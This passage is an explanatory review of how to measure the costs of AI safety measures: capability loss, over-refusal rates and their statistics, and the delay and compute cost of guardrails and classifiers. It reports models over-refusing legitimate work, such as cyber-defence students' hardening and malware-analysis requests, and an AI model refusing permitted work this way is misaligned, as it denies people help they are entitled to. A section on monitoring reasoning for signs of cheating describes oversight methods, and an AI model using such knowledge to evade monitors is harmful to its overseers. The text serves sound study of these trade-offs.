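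There are two reasons not to read their result as a tax of zero. First, both models had already had safety training from their makers, so the baseline excludes any capability lost in that training. Second, the 1,000 protected prompts covered only common sense, mathematics and code, and the mathematics prompts came from the same collection as GSM8K, one of the seven tests. The method did well at preserving the abilities those prompts covered, but translation, which declined badly in InstructGPT, was neither protected nor tested.

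Low-rank training works on a similar principle. Developers leave the original weights unchanged and train a small added component that can change the model in only a few directions. Young reports that Mou and others (2025) kept most capability losses within 1% this way, though mathematics and coding declined somewhat. Lin and colleagues found that low-rank training preserved old abilities but reduced reward.

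Developers can also act earlier, during pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added invented documents about AI systems behaving well to the pretraining text of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. These documents made up about 1% of the text. The researchers then asked the model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. Adding the documents reduced the share of bad choices from 45% to 9%. The researchers measured capability only after further training. At that stage, with a prompt asking the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, the share of bad choices was 34% without the documents and 9% with them.

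The average score on seven capability tests fell from 49% to 45% when the documents were present throughout pretraining, and to 47% when they were added only near the end. Tice and colleagues call this a minimal safety tax, but some scores fell much further than the average. With the documents present throughout, ARC Easy (school science) fell from 85% to 74%, and PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) from 66% to 55%. PIQA offers two answers to each question, so guessing gets about 50%. The model's margin over guessing therefore fell from about 16 points to 5, a loss of more than two-thirds of the ability that the test can detect.

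It is uncertain whether the documents caused that. Training each version took about 20,000 hours of high-end chip time, so Tice and colleagues trained each one only once and could not tell how much scores vary between runs. They also note that earlier researchers had tuned the original text mix on several of these tests, including the two whose scores fell most, so adding almost any other text might lower the scores. A good control would be a model trained with the same amount of invented text on an unrelated subject.

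### How the benchmark decides the answer

A test shows little loss when it is too easy or too hard. After SafeChain training, s1.1 fell from 91.6% to 87.4% on MATH500 and from 40% to 30% on the much harder AIME24. It lost about a twentieth of the problems it could solve on the first test and a quarter on the second. On an even easier test, it might have lost nothing. Llama3-8B solved only 5.7% of the problems in OlympiadBench, a collection of competition problems, so no safety method could have lowered its score there by more than 5.7 points. Tests on which the baseline gets a middling score are the most informative. However, AIME24 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so its sampling error is large.

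Researchers may also find no tax if their test never triggers the safety mechanism. A guardrail that looks for requests about weapons will let every school mathematics problem through, so it won't change the score on a test of those problems. For safety training, such a test detects damage to the model's general abilities but misses changes in how the model handles sensitive subjects. A mechanism could spoil most answers about computer security without changing the score on a benchmark that has no security questions. If the benchmark does include them, the measured loss also depends on whether refusals count as failures.

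Developers also tend to test what is easy to score. Public benchmarks focus heavily on classification and question answering, which have correct answers. These tasks made up only about 18% of customers' use of OpenAI's models in Ouyang and colleagues' data.

Calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, is one property that right-or-wrong scoring misses. If a model gets 70 of 100 questions right both before and after safety training, but its average stated confidence rises from 70% to 90%, the benchmark shows no tax. Yet a user who relies on that confidence to decide which answers to check is worse off. Young credits Hu and others (2025) with extending the alignment tax to calibration.

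The InstructGPT results contain an indirect sign of the same problem. Ouyang and colleagues gave their models pairs of sentences designed to reveal social bias and measured how undecided each model was between the two, on a scale where 1 means no preference. GPT-3 scored 0.41. The model trained on contractors' sample answers scored 0.24, meaning it was much more decided. The model trained with RLHF and the pretraining remedy scored 0.41 again. These pairs have no correct sentence, so the test doesn't measure calibration. It does show that alignment work can shift a model's certainty considerably without accuracy tests detecting the change.

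A loss of variety in a model's output is even easier to overlook. A model that offers every customer the same five slogans can still pass any test that grades one answer at a time. To detect the loss, a tester has to collect many answers to the same prompt from both the baseline and the safer model, then compare how much each model's answers vary.

### Converting lost performance into computation

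Percentages on different tests are hard to compare, and harder still to put in a budget. Leike's conversion avoids this by expressing a loss as the extra computation needed to recover it. When that computation goes on extra attempts, the tax is

T = 100 × (average number of attempts − 1)

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* gives a tax of 40% for writing four answers on 10% of tasks, because it counts all four as extra. But its figure of 100% for always writing two answers counts only the second as extra. Counted the same way, the tax in the first case is 30%.

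Converting lost accuracy into extra computation can change how serious the loss looks. s1.1's score on AIME24 fell from 40% to 30% with SafeChain and to 13.3% with DirectRefusal. The estimates here assume that all problems are equally hard, that attempts are independent, and that the system always recognises a correct answer. The SafeChain model then solves 30% of problems in one attempt and 1 − 0.7² = 51% in two. To get back to 40%, it needs a second attempt on 10/21 of the problems, a tax of about 48%. The DirectRefusal model solves 35% in three attempts and 44% in four, so it needs about 3.6 on average, a tax of about 260%. DirectRefusal's loss is 2.7 times as large as SafeChain's in percentage points, but more than five times as large in computation.

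Those assumptions probably understate the tax, because a model that fails a problem once will often fail it again in the same way. Loss of variety makes such repeats more likely, and choosing the best answer also takes computation. But a model that has learned to think briefly uses less computation per attempt, which lowers the tax, so counting the tokens written is more accurate than counting attempts.

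### The monitorability tax

OpenAI later used the same idea for a different safety measure, monitoring what a reasoning model writes before it answers. A second model checks this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, such as an intention to cheat on a coding task. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which presents research from *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan, Wang and colleagues, reports that this works much better than monitoring only the model's actions and answers, and that it works better when the model reasons for longer.

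Developers can reach about the same capability with a large model that reasons briefly or a smaller one that reasons for longer, and the smaller one is easier to monitor. To measure this tradeoff, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied about a hundredfold, ran each at several levels of reasoning effort, and compared how easy they were to monitor at equal capability.

The post uses "monitorability tax" in two senses. The first is the extra computation that the smaller model needs to match the large one, which is Leike's conversion. The second is a small loss of capability, because the developer could have used that extra computation to let the large model think for longer and got a slightly better result. Both describe the same decision, but the first compares the small model with the large one as originally run, and the second compares it with the large one given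 the same total computation as the small one. Anyone quoting a monitorability tax should say which sense they mean.

OpenAI trained each model only once, and one of the middle-sized models noticeably did not fit the pattern of the others. The capability tests covered mathematics, science and coding, the subjects the models had trained on, so the loss might be larger in other subjects. The comparison also leaves out the time users spend waiting for the longer reasoning.

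### A theory of the tax

All these methods measure the tax after the capability has been lost. Young's geometric theory is an attempt to predict the tax beforehand. Safety training shifts the model's internal representation of text. The theory caps the length of that shift at B, because developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from where it started. The safety gain is the part of the shift that lies along the safety direction.

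Young's squared-cosine formula for the tax rate covers one ability. Real models have many, and their directions together span what Young calls the capability subspace. Let v be the safety direction, with length 1, and let Pv be its projection onto that subspace, which is the part of v that overlaps with the abilities. The tax rate is the squared length of the projection:

τ = ‖Pv‖²

By Pythagoras, the part of v outside the subspace has squared length 1 − τ. A developer who wants to leave every ability untouched can use only that part, so the largest tax-free safety gain is

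B√(1 − τ)

If τ is 0.1, the developer gets √0.9, or about 95%, of the greatest possible gain without losing capability. If τ is 0.5, the figure is 71%, and if τ is 0.9, it is 32%.

To collect the full safety gain when τ is 0.1, the developer has to move straight along the safety direction. This shifts the abilities by B√0.1, or 32% of the whole budget, for an extra 5% of safety. If the theory is roughly right, developers who insist on the highest possible safety score shift abilities far more than those who stop slightly short. The shift could be a loss or a gain, since τ has no sign.

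The number of abilities matters too. Fifty unrelated abilities with a tax rate of 0.01 each add up to a τ of 0.5, but a developer who checks three of them would think safety had almost no effect on capability. Niu and colleagues saw something similar when they protected 2,000 ordinary prompts instead of 500, which preserved more capability but made safety worse.

The theory assumes that a model represents safety and each ability as directions in its internal space. Young cites earlier evidence that refusal behaves roughly like a single direction, but a subtle judgement, such as whether a chemistry question is homework or a synthesis plan, may not. The mathematics also holds only for small changes and average behaviour, so it doesn't cover users who try to break the safeguards.

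Young shows that the theory fits earlier results on the null-space method, low-rank training, weight averaging and the heavy losses in reasoning, but concedes that other geometric theories would fit them equally well and does not count them as evidence. A real test would be to calculate τ for a range of abilities, then align the model and check whether the abilities with the highest τ lose the most. Young proposes this experiment but has not run it.

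Part of the overlap between safety and an ability should also shrink as models grow, because it arises only when a small model has to pack too much into too little space. Young expects this for arithmetic and translation, but not for persuasive writing or chemistry, where the harmless and harmful uses draw on the same knowledge. The InstructGPT scores allow a rough check. RLHF without the pretraining remedy lowered translation scores by 9.7 points at 1.3 billion parameters, 5.5 at 6 billion and 13.4 at 175 billion, so the loss did not shrink steadily with size. This doesn't refute the theory, because InstructGPT's training aimed at helpfulness more than safety, and a drop in score is not the same as τ. But it is a reason to run the proper experiment before using τ to plan a training run.

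## Measuring wrongly refused and weakened answers

A safety mechanism can make a model less useful without changing its benchmark scores, by withholding or weakening answers to harmless requests. Researchers usually summarise this loss as an over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the system refuses. This rate depends on what they classify as a refusal, where the requests come from and whether they count requests, sessions, users or tasks.

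### Five outcomes of a harmless request

| Outcome | What the user gets | Does a refusal rate count it? |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | The help the baseline would have given | No, rightly |
| Hedged or partial answer | Some help, with warnings or missing details | Depends on the grader |
| Refusal | No help | Yes |
| Fallback | An answer from a less capable model | No |
| Answer weakened without notice | An answer that looks complete but is worse than the baseline's | No |

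Suppose 1,000 harmless requests lead to 20 refusals, 30 partial answers, 40 fallbacks and 60 answers weakened without telling the user. The strict refusal rate is 2%, but 15% of the requests got less help than the baseline would have given.

Developers can count fallbacks from their own logs, as Anthropic did for Claude Fable 5. The loss from each fallback depends on the request, since a weaker model may handle a simple question just as well. Answers weakened without notice are much harder to find because nothing in the text shows that they were weakened. A researcher has to compare them with the baseline's answers to the same requests, as Yoon and colleagues did.

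Grading methods differ most on partial answers. Suppose a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for, and the model only suggests hiring a security consultant. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) uses OR-Bench's grading method, which treats an alternative suggestion without an answer as an indirect refusal and counts it. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) includes a yes-or-no test for direct refusals such as "I'm sorry, I can't do that", which the same reply would probably pass. The paper also has a five-point severity scale, on which both a soft or partial refusal like this one and a hedged answer that leaves out key details score 2.

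Automatic graders add errors. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that safety classifiers are unsuitable for detecting over-refusal, because a refusal contains nothing harmful and is correctly labeled safe. In the paper's test on Google's Gemma models, Meta's classifier LlamaGuard-3 usually found less over-refusal in the fine-tuned versions than a search for stock phrases such as "I am unable to". Phrase matching works poorly on pretrained models, which don't reliably refuse in stock phrases. If a pretrained model is the baseline, phrase matching may miss some of its refusals and overstate the alignment tax.

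### How over-refusal test sets are built

The over-refusal test set *XSTest* (2023) uses harmless prompts that look dangerous, often because of a single word. *XSTest* concluded that models were too sensitive to certain safety-related words. It also found an odd kind of refusal. One setup of Meta's Llama 2 readily explained how to blow up a balloon, while another called such questions "not meaningful" and didn't answer. A search for stock refusal phrases could easily miss that reply.

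*OR-Bench* (2024) used a language model to write harmful requests and rewrite them into harmless ones that still sounded dangerous, then used other models to check the results. This produced 80,000 prompts, far more than people could write by hand, but the evidence that they are harmless comes largely from the models that checked them.

*AOR-Bench* (2026) extends the idea to models that take audio as input. The average over-refusal rate was 66.2% for Gemini-2.5, 48.8% for Qwen3-Omni and 45.4% for MiMo-V2-Omni. The rate fell for every model when the researchers added a written description of the background, so missing context probably caused some of the refusals.

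Developers of these test sets choose prompts that are likely to cause refusals, so the percentages don't estimate how often a model refuses ordinary users. Gemini-2.5, for example, does not refuse two-thirds of its users' harmless requests. The sets are good for comparing systems on identical prompts and for finding particular failures.

OR-Bench found a rank correlation of 0.89 between safety and over-refusal across 32 models, according to tianpan.co's *The Refusal Audit* (2026). The article concludes that improving one almost always worsens the other. The correlation doesn't establish that, because it mostly reflects how cautious each developer chose to be. A better classifier can increase safety and reduce over-refusal at the same time.

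### What real traffic adds

To estimate the cost in ordinary use, a developer has to sample ordinary requests. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, did both kinds of measurement on the same guardrail, a pair of safety classifiers that Anthropic had trained to block help with chemical weapons:

| Sample | Measured over-refusal |
|---|---|
| 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 points more refusals than without the classifiers |
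| 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs | 3.4% blocked, beyond the 3.6% the model refused itself |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test | 1.50% flagged |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, the PhD-level science test | 26.05% flagged |

The rate varies almost seventyfold across the four rows, although the guardrail is the same in each. All four figures can be correct, but only the first describes Claude.ai's general traffic, and that sample covered only Free and Pro users. The other rows would be more useful to a chemistry department.

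Sharma and colleagues allowed for this difference when they tuned the classifiers. They accepted up to 5 points of extra false positives on OR-Bench, but only 0.5 points on multi-turn WildChat conversations. Because they used OR-Bench for tuning, it could no longer serve as an independent test of the finished system.

Requests in real traffic aren't labelled as harmful or harmless, so the flag rate in the logs doesn't show how many requests were wrongly flagged. A developer can have people review the flagged requests to count the harmless ones. To find answers that were weakened without notice, reviewers also need a sample of unflagged requests. Even then, the logs can understate the effect of wrong refusals, because people who expect a refusal stop asking.

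### Requests, sessions, users and tasks

A small rate per request can become a large rate per session. If a system wrongly refuses a share p of harmless requests, and the refusals are independent, the share of n-request sessions with at least one refusal is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each request has a 0.5% chance of being wrongly refused, a user who makes 20 requests in a session has about a 9.5% chance of at least one wrong refusal. Over ten such sessions in a month, that chance rises to 63%.

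Refusals usually come in clusters, since a person who asks one question about a sensitive subject often asks several more. If 0.5% of requests are refused, the share of sessions with a refusal could be anywhere from 0.5%, if refusals fill entire sessions, to 10%, if no session has more than one. A developer who wants the session rate therefore has to count the sessions that contain a refusal.

The task rate depends on what happens after a refusal. If an AI agent needs 20 requests to finish a job and a single refusal stops it, the 9.5% is the share of jobs that fail. If the agent can rephrase the request or find another way to do the job, fewer jobs fail, although each recovery takes time.

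Comparing rates measured in different units can create an apparent improvement. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran newer classifiers on a month of real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and flagged 0.05% of them. They call this substantially lower than the 0.38% from Sharma and colleagues, but that figure was a rise in refusals measured on conversations, while theirs is a share of requests. If the average conversation had eight requests and flags were independent, 0.05% per request would be about 0.4% per conversation, which is no lower than 0.38%.

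The paper also reports that the previous generation of classifiers refused 0.073% of queries. By this fairer comparison, the newer system reduced refusals by about a third, not by the 87% obtained by mixing units. It also had the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities of the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues compared, so it gave better protection with fewer refusals, contrary to the pattern across models in OR-Bench.

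### Refusals in a cyber-defence competition

In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues at Scale AI analysed 2,390 real single-turn conversations in which users with a known purpose asked a language model for help. The users were student teams at the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where they defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024), OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. All three models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how often current models refuse.

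The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. By task, the refusal rate was 43.8% for system hardening (making a system's configuration more secure), 34.3% for malware analysis and zero for log analysis. The models refused 30.5% of requests with any of 11 security keywords, such as "exploit" or "payload", which is 2.72 times the 11.2% rate for other requests.

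*Defensive Refusal Bias* compares requests with and without keywords by dividing the whole dataset, so the requests with a keyword may also have asked for riskier things, although the paper calls the two groups semantically equivalent. Keywords explain few of the refusals. The published percentages fit 36 refusals among the 118 requests with a keyword and 255 among the requests without one. A classifier that the researchers trained to predict refusals from only keywords and claims of authorisation scored 0.572, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Another that used a numerical representation of each request's meaning scored 0.827.

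Students who said they had permission, for example by mentioning the "blue team" (the defenders), were refused more often than those who didn't (21.8% versus 11.6%). When a request contained both a keyword and such a statement, the refusal rate was 50%. Judging by the percentages, that was about 5 refusals in 10 requests, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%.

Campbell and colleagues then rewrote refused requests to remove the claim of authorisation, and the rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that fall may be due to chance. Models often give different answers to the same request, so a few refused requests would probably have succeeded if sent again unchanged. Resending the original requests would have controlled for this.

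#### How well the study counted refusals

The 12.2% combines outright refusals, soft refusals and generic advice that avoids useful detail. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), a post about the study, contradicts the paper by describing all 12.2% as outright refusals and saying that weakened answers would raise the figure further.

The researchers detected all three kinds by matching phrases, including "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". A good explanation of a computer virus might contain either one, so the high rate for malware analysis may be partly a measurement error. The method would also miss generic advice that contains none of the phrases.

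To check phrase matching, three of the researchers labelled 200 answers by hand. Phrase matching flagged 100 answers as refusals, the human majority flagged 70, and the two agreed on 160 of the 200. Phrase matching therefore wrongly flagged 35 answers and missed 5 refusals. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their published rates are upper bounds.

That conclusion doesn't hold for the overall rate. Phrase matching flagged half of this sample but only 12.2% of the full dataset, so flagged answers were heavily overrepresented in the check. If the sample was otherwise random, the corrected rate for the full dataset is

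0.122 × 65% + 0.878 × 5% = 12.3%

which is almost exactly the published figure. The false alarms and the missed refusals happen to cancel out. The correction is rough, because it depends on only five missed refusals, and the errors may not cancel within a category such as malware analysis.

#### What the design cannot show

The study does not include a model without safety training for comparison, so it cannot isolate the alignment tax. It also treats every request as legitimate because of where it came from. One student asked for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. The student had a good reason, but an attacker could send the same request. Refusing the student is a real cost, although a model given only the text may be unable to help the student without also helping the attacker.

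The study also does not establish that refusals harmed the defence. Its conversations were single-turn, so it could not track whether a student rephrased the question and got an answer soon after. The paper describes a plan to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but reports no result.

### Sampling error

Any rate from a sample would have come out somewhat differently with another sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard way to estimate by how much. For a yes-or-no outcome with rate p in n independent cases,

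standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

and the 95% confidence interval is the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95% of samples. For delays, costs or partial scores, the variance of the measurements replaces p(1 − p).

When two systems each have their own independent sample, the standard error of the difference between them is

√(SE₁² + SE₂²)

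This matters for capability scores as well as refusals. For example, SafeChain training lowered the reasoning model s1.1's AIME24 score by 10 points, or three problems out of 30. By this formula, the 95% interval for the change runs from a 34-point loss to a 14-point gain.

#### The 19 extra refusals

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the work of Sharma and colleagues, states that the 0.38-percentage-point rise in refusals on 5,000 conversations was not statistically significant. The rise amounts to about 19 conversations.

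An interval for the rise requires the refusal rate without the classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues show only as a bar in a chart. Assume that it was 1%, and that each system had an independent sample of 5,000. The standard error of the difference is then

√(0.01 × 0.99 / 5,000 + 0.0138 × 0.9862 / 5,000) = 0.217 points

and the 95% interval is about −0.05 to 0.81 points. The data are compatible with no rise at all, but also with one twice as large as the one Anthropic reported. If the starting rate was 2%, the interval widens to about −0.19 to 0.95.

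"Not significant" therefore does not mean "no cost". Under the same assumptions, a test of this size would detect a true rise of 0.38 points only about 42% of the time. Miller gives a formula for the sample needed to detect a difference δ. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection, its version for independent samples is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / δ²

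This gives about 12,800 conversations for each system.

#### Using the same requests for both systems

The samples are probably not independent here, and assuming that they are makes the evidence look weaker than it is. Sharma and colleagues describe one sample of 5,000 conversations. In their WildChat chemistry test, they ran the classifiers on answers that the unguarded model had already written and counted the additional blocks. If they did the same with the 5,000 conversations, each of the 19 additional blocks is a conversation that the model would have answered and the classifiers stopped. The rise is then 19 in 5,000, with a 95% interval of about 0.21 to 0.55 percentage points. The interval excludes zero, so the classifiers caused a small but real increase in blocked conversations.

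Miller recommends such a paired analysis whenever two systems answer the same questions. It uses the difference between the systems' scores on each question, which largely cancels out the variation caused by some questions being harder than others. This makes the estimate more precise without extra data, but outsiders can't do the analysis from two published averages, so developers should publish the paired difference and its standard error.

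#### When the cases are not independent

Intervals can also be too narrow if the calculation treats related questions as independent. Reading tests often include several questions about the same passage, and a model that misinterprets the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller found that accounting for these clusters tripled the standard error on the reading test DROP. It almost doubled the standard error on MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics questions in several languages.

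Refusal data are also clustered. Twenty requests from one chemist provide less information than one request each from 20 people. A developer who samples traffic should cluster standard errors by user or sample only one request per user. An analysis that pools several languages should not treat translations of the same prompt as independent.

### Showing that a cost is small enough

Ordinary significance testing rewards a poor experiment. A developer who hopes to report no significant cost can test fewer conversations, which widens the interval until it includes zero. Non-inferiority testing removes this advantage. Medical researchers use it to check that a new treatment is not unacceptably worse than an established one, and it works equally well for safety mechanisms:

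1. Before collecting data, the tester fixes the largest tolerable loss, called the margin.
2. The tester measures the loss against the baseline and calculates its 95% confidence interval.
3. The mechanism passes only if the upper end of the interval is below the margin.

If Anthropic had fixed a margin of 1 percentage point for its classifiers, they would have passed, since the upper end of the interval is 0.81 points with independent samples and 0.55 with paired ones. With a margin of 0.5 points they would have failed either way, though only narrowly in the paired analysis. A failure would mean that 5,000 conversations were too few to rule out an increase in refusals of more than 0.5 points, not that the classifiers caused one.

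A statistically significant cost can still be acceptable, though people often confuse the two questions. The paired result's interval lies entirely above zero, so the cost is statistically significant, and entirely below 1 point, so the cost is acceptable at that margin.

The method works for any metric, including benchmark scores, response times and computing bills, as long as the sample is large enough for the margin. AIME24, with only 30 problems, was too small to rule out a 5-point loss in the SafeChain experiment. In an example with typical values, Miller calculates that a test needs about 970 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. A non-inferiority test with a 3-point margin needs a similar number if the true loss is zero.

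Non-inferiority testing has two weaknesses. A tester who sees the results first can choose a margin that the mechanism will pass, so the margin needs a dated record from before the results were known. An insensitive measure also makes passing easier. If a mechanism weakens answers without refusing, a test that counts only refusals will show a difference near zero, and a larger sample will make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

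### Measuring very low rates

The rarer the refusals, the more requests it takes to measure them well. To estimate a rate p to within d on either side, with 95% confidence, a developer needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

For a rate of 0.05% and a precision of 0.01 percentage points, this is

3.84 × 0.0005 × 0.9995 / 0.0001² ≈ 190,000 requests

Such a sample would contain only about 96 flagged requests, so people could review them all to find the false positives. The calculation assumes that requests are independent. If clustering by user tripled the standard error, as clustering by passage did on DROP, the developer would need to sample nine times as many requests, or about 1.7 million.

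A company with less traffic can still set an upper limit on its rate of wrong refusals. If it sends n independent harmless requests and the system refuses none, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 0.05%, it needs 6,000 such requests with no refusals.

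## Measuring delay, computation and money

A safety mechanism can leave every answer unchanged and still be expensive, because its checks take time and someone has to pay for the computers that run them. Developers measure these costs in several ways:

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Extra delay | Response time with the safety mechanism minus response time without it |
| Time to first word | How long the user waits before the answer starts to appear |
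| Throughput | Requests or tokens that the system handles per second |
| Peak memory | The most memory that the system needs at any moment |
| Arithmetic operations | Additions and multiplications per request or token (often called FLOPs) |
| Price per request | What the computation for one request costs in money |

Anyone who reports an added delay has to say which response time they mean. The survey *Efficient Reasoning Models* (2025) distinguishes end-to-end latency, the time from receiving a request to finishing the answer, from next-token latency, the time to produce each token. Time to first word also matters. Suppose a model starts its answer after 0.5 seconds and finishes after 10 seconds. If a guardrail withholds the text until a classifier has checked all of it, which takes another 0.2 seconds, the answer finishes only 2% later, but the wait for the first word grows from 0.5 to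 10.2 seconds.

Sharma and colleagues required their chemical-weapons classifiers to keep the wait for the first word short. Their output classifier updates its score after every token, so the user can see the answer as the model writes it, and the system cuts the answer off once the score passes the threshold. The faster start reduces safety slightly, because the user may read something harmful before the cutoff. In a test on 10,000 answers from attempts to get past the safeguards, the cutoff came too late in 1.17% of cases.

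### Why the measures disagree

Measures of a model's efficiency can disagree, but researchers often report one and assume that the others would agree with it. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an image model that cuts each picture into square patches. With patches 8 pixels wide, the model has 86.5 million parameters, needs 78.5 billion operations per image and takes 7.17 milliseconds. With patches 64 pixels wide, it has 95.3 million parameters, needs 0.93 billion operations and takes 0.11 milliseconds. The second version has 10% more parameters but needs 84 times fewer operations and runs 65 times faster.

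Operation counts and running time can also rank models differently, because a chip can do some operations simultaneously but must do others in sequence. *The Framework Tax* (2023) gives this as one reason operation counts often fail to predict real speed. Dehghani and colleagues compared a model with many layers to one with fewer, wider layers. The deeper model looked clearly better by parameters and operations, but not by speed, because the wider one could do more of its work at once.

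Safety mechanisms can change places in the same way. Here are three invented ones:

| Mechanism | Extra computation | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|
| A large classifier reads the request while the model starts its answer | 25% | 0 seconds |
| A small classifier has to finish before the model starts | 2% | 0.3 seconds |
| The model writes two answers at once and a checker picks the safer one | 100% | 0.1 seconds |

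The small classifier is the cheapest and the slowest. A company that processes documents overnight should prefer it, while the maker of a voice assistant might pay more for the large one to reduce the delay. Peak memory can change either choice. A classifier with 8 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, needs 16 gigabytes of memory before it processes any text. If that doesn't fit on the chip beside the main model, the developer needs another chip, even if the classifier rarely runs.

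Dehghani and colleagues recommend reporting every available measure and limiting any claim of efficiency to the exact setup tested.

### Averages and slow cases

Suppose a quick first check passes 95% of requests with no noticeable delay and sends the other 5% to a larger classifier, which takes two seconds. The mean extra delay is 0.1 seconds and the median is zero. The 99th percentile, the value that at most 1% of requests exceed, is two seconds. A developer who publishes only the median could truthfully report no extra delay. But an AI agent that makes 20 requests in a row would have a 64% chance of at least one two-second wait, if the checks are independent.

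Calculating the 99th percentile of extra delay requires running the same requests with and without the mechanism. Subtracting one system's 99th percentile response time from the other's can give a very different result. For example, 2% of answers might take 30 seconds because they are long, while a classifier adds two seconds to 5% of requests, all of them with short answers. The 99th percentile response time is then 30 seconds in both systems, so the subtraction gives zero, but the 99th percentile of extra delay is two seconds.

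### Batch size and hardware

Chips work more efficiently when they process many requests in a batch. If a chip processes a batch of 100 requests in one second, its throughput is 100 requests per second, but each user still waits a second.

Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, provide a good example. Their guardrail, LR-Guard, learned from an earlier one called ARBITER, which writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. LR-Guard does the equivalent work in its internal representations and writes much less. The researchers timed both on the same type of chip, an Nvidia H100:

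| | One request at a time | Batches of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| ARBITER, time per request | 9,821 ms | 664 ms |
| LR-Guard, time per request | 505 ms | 61 ms |
| Speed-up | 19.4 times | 10.9 times |

The times in the last column are probably the time for the whole batch divided by 50, not how long anyone would wait. ARBITER's published throughput at that batch size, 1.51 requests per second, is 1 divided by 0.664 seconds. If so, the whole batch would take about 33 seconds with ARBITER and 3 seconds with LR-Guard. For LR-Guard, batching cut the chip time per request eightfold but made the wait up to six times as long.

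The speed-up also depends on what the guardrail has to write. LR-Guard is 133 times faster than ARBITER when both give only a verdict, one request at a time, but 3.5 times faster when it has to reconstruct the written reasoning. These figures all compare LR-Guard with a slower guardrail, so they don't measure an alignment tax. Compared with having no guardrail, LR-Guard still adds about half a second of processing to a single request. Islam and colleagues warn against comparing times across papers, since hardware, batch sizes and test settings differ.

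### How Anthropic arrived at 23.7%

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers added 23.7% to the compute cost of the unguarded model, according to Anthropic's announcement in 2025. Sharma and colleagues estimated this figure by applying Anthropic's public price per token to a sample of 1,000 Claude.ai exchanges, which averaged 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens. The two classifiers, one for input and one for output, were versions of the small model Claude 3.5 Haiku and guarded the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

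Haiku's list price at the time was $0.80 per million input tokens. Sonnet's was $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Ignoring the single token that the input classifier writes, the overhead is

0.80 × (19,323 + 607) / (3 × 19,323 + 15 × 607) = 23.8%

which matches the published figure almost exactly. The 23.7% is therefore a ratio of prices, and it equals the ratio of computation only if Anthropic's profit margin was the same on both models.

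The figure also depends heavily on the traffic. Claude.ai's average input was 32 times as long as its output, perhaps because people upload documents and continue long conversations. For a short exchange with 500 input tokens and 500 output tokens, the same formula gives 8.9%. The classifiers only read text, which is cheap, while most of the main model's cost in such an exchange comes from writing. A company with short chats would overestimate its bill if it used Anthropic's percentage.

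Classifier size matters even more. An earlier prototype guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers built from Sonnet itself, which would have added about 89% by the same formula. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) similarly warns that checking everything with a comparably capable model could double the cost. The prototype also refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, so it was impractical even with unlimited computing power.

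### One system, three cost figures

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues published the costs of three successors. The exchange classifier reads the answer together with the request, which makes disguised harmful answers easier to recognise. In the two-stage cascade, a classifier that needs less compute screens every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to a better classifier. The production system replaces that first classifier with a probe, a very small detector that reads the main model's internal signals.

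The paper sets the cost of the last generation at 100. The two estimated columns below assume that this last generation cost 23.7% of the main model's bill, and they use the Sonnet prices above:

| System | Cost index | Estimated share of the model's own cost | Estimated cost per 100,000 requests | Refusals per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 23.7% | $1,590 | 73 |
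| Exchange classifier | 150 | 35.6% | $2,385 | 38 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 6.6% | $442 | 36 |
| Production system | 3.5 | 0.8% | $56 | 50 |

Three published descriptions of the production system's cost sound incompatible but differ mainly in their denominators:

- "40 times cheaper" compares it with the exchange classifier, the most expensive system in the table (150 / 3.5 = 43). Compared with the last generation, it is 29 times cheaper.
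- "3.5%" is its cost as a percentage of the last generation's. The paper's column heading is "Relative Compute Overhead (%)", so a hurried reader could easily take 3.5% as the addition to the model's own bill.
- "About 1%" is the addition to the model's own bill, which Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a post about the paper, gives for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The table's estimate is 3.5% of 23.7%, or 0.8%.

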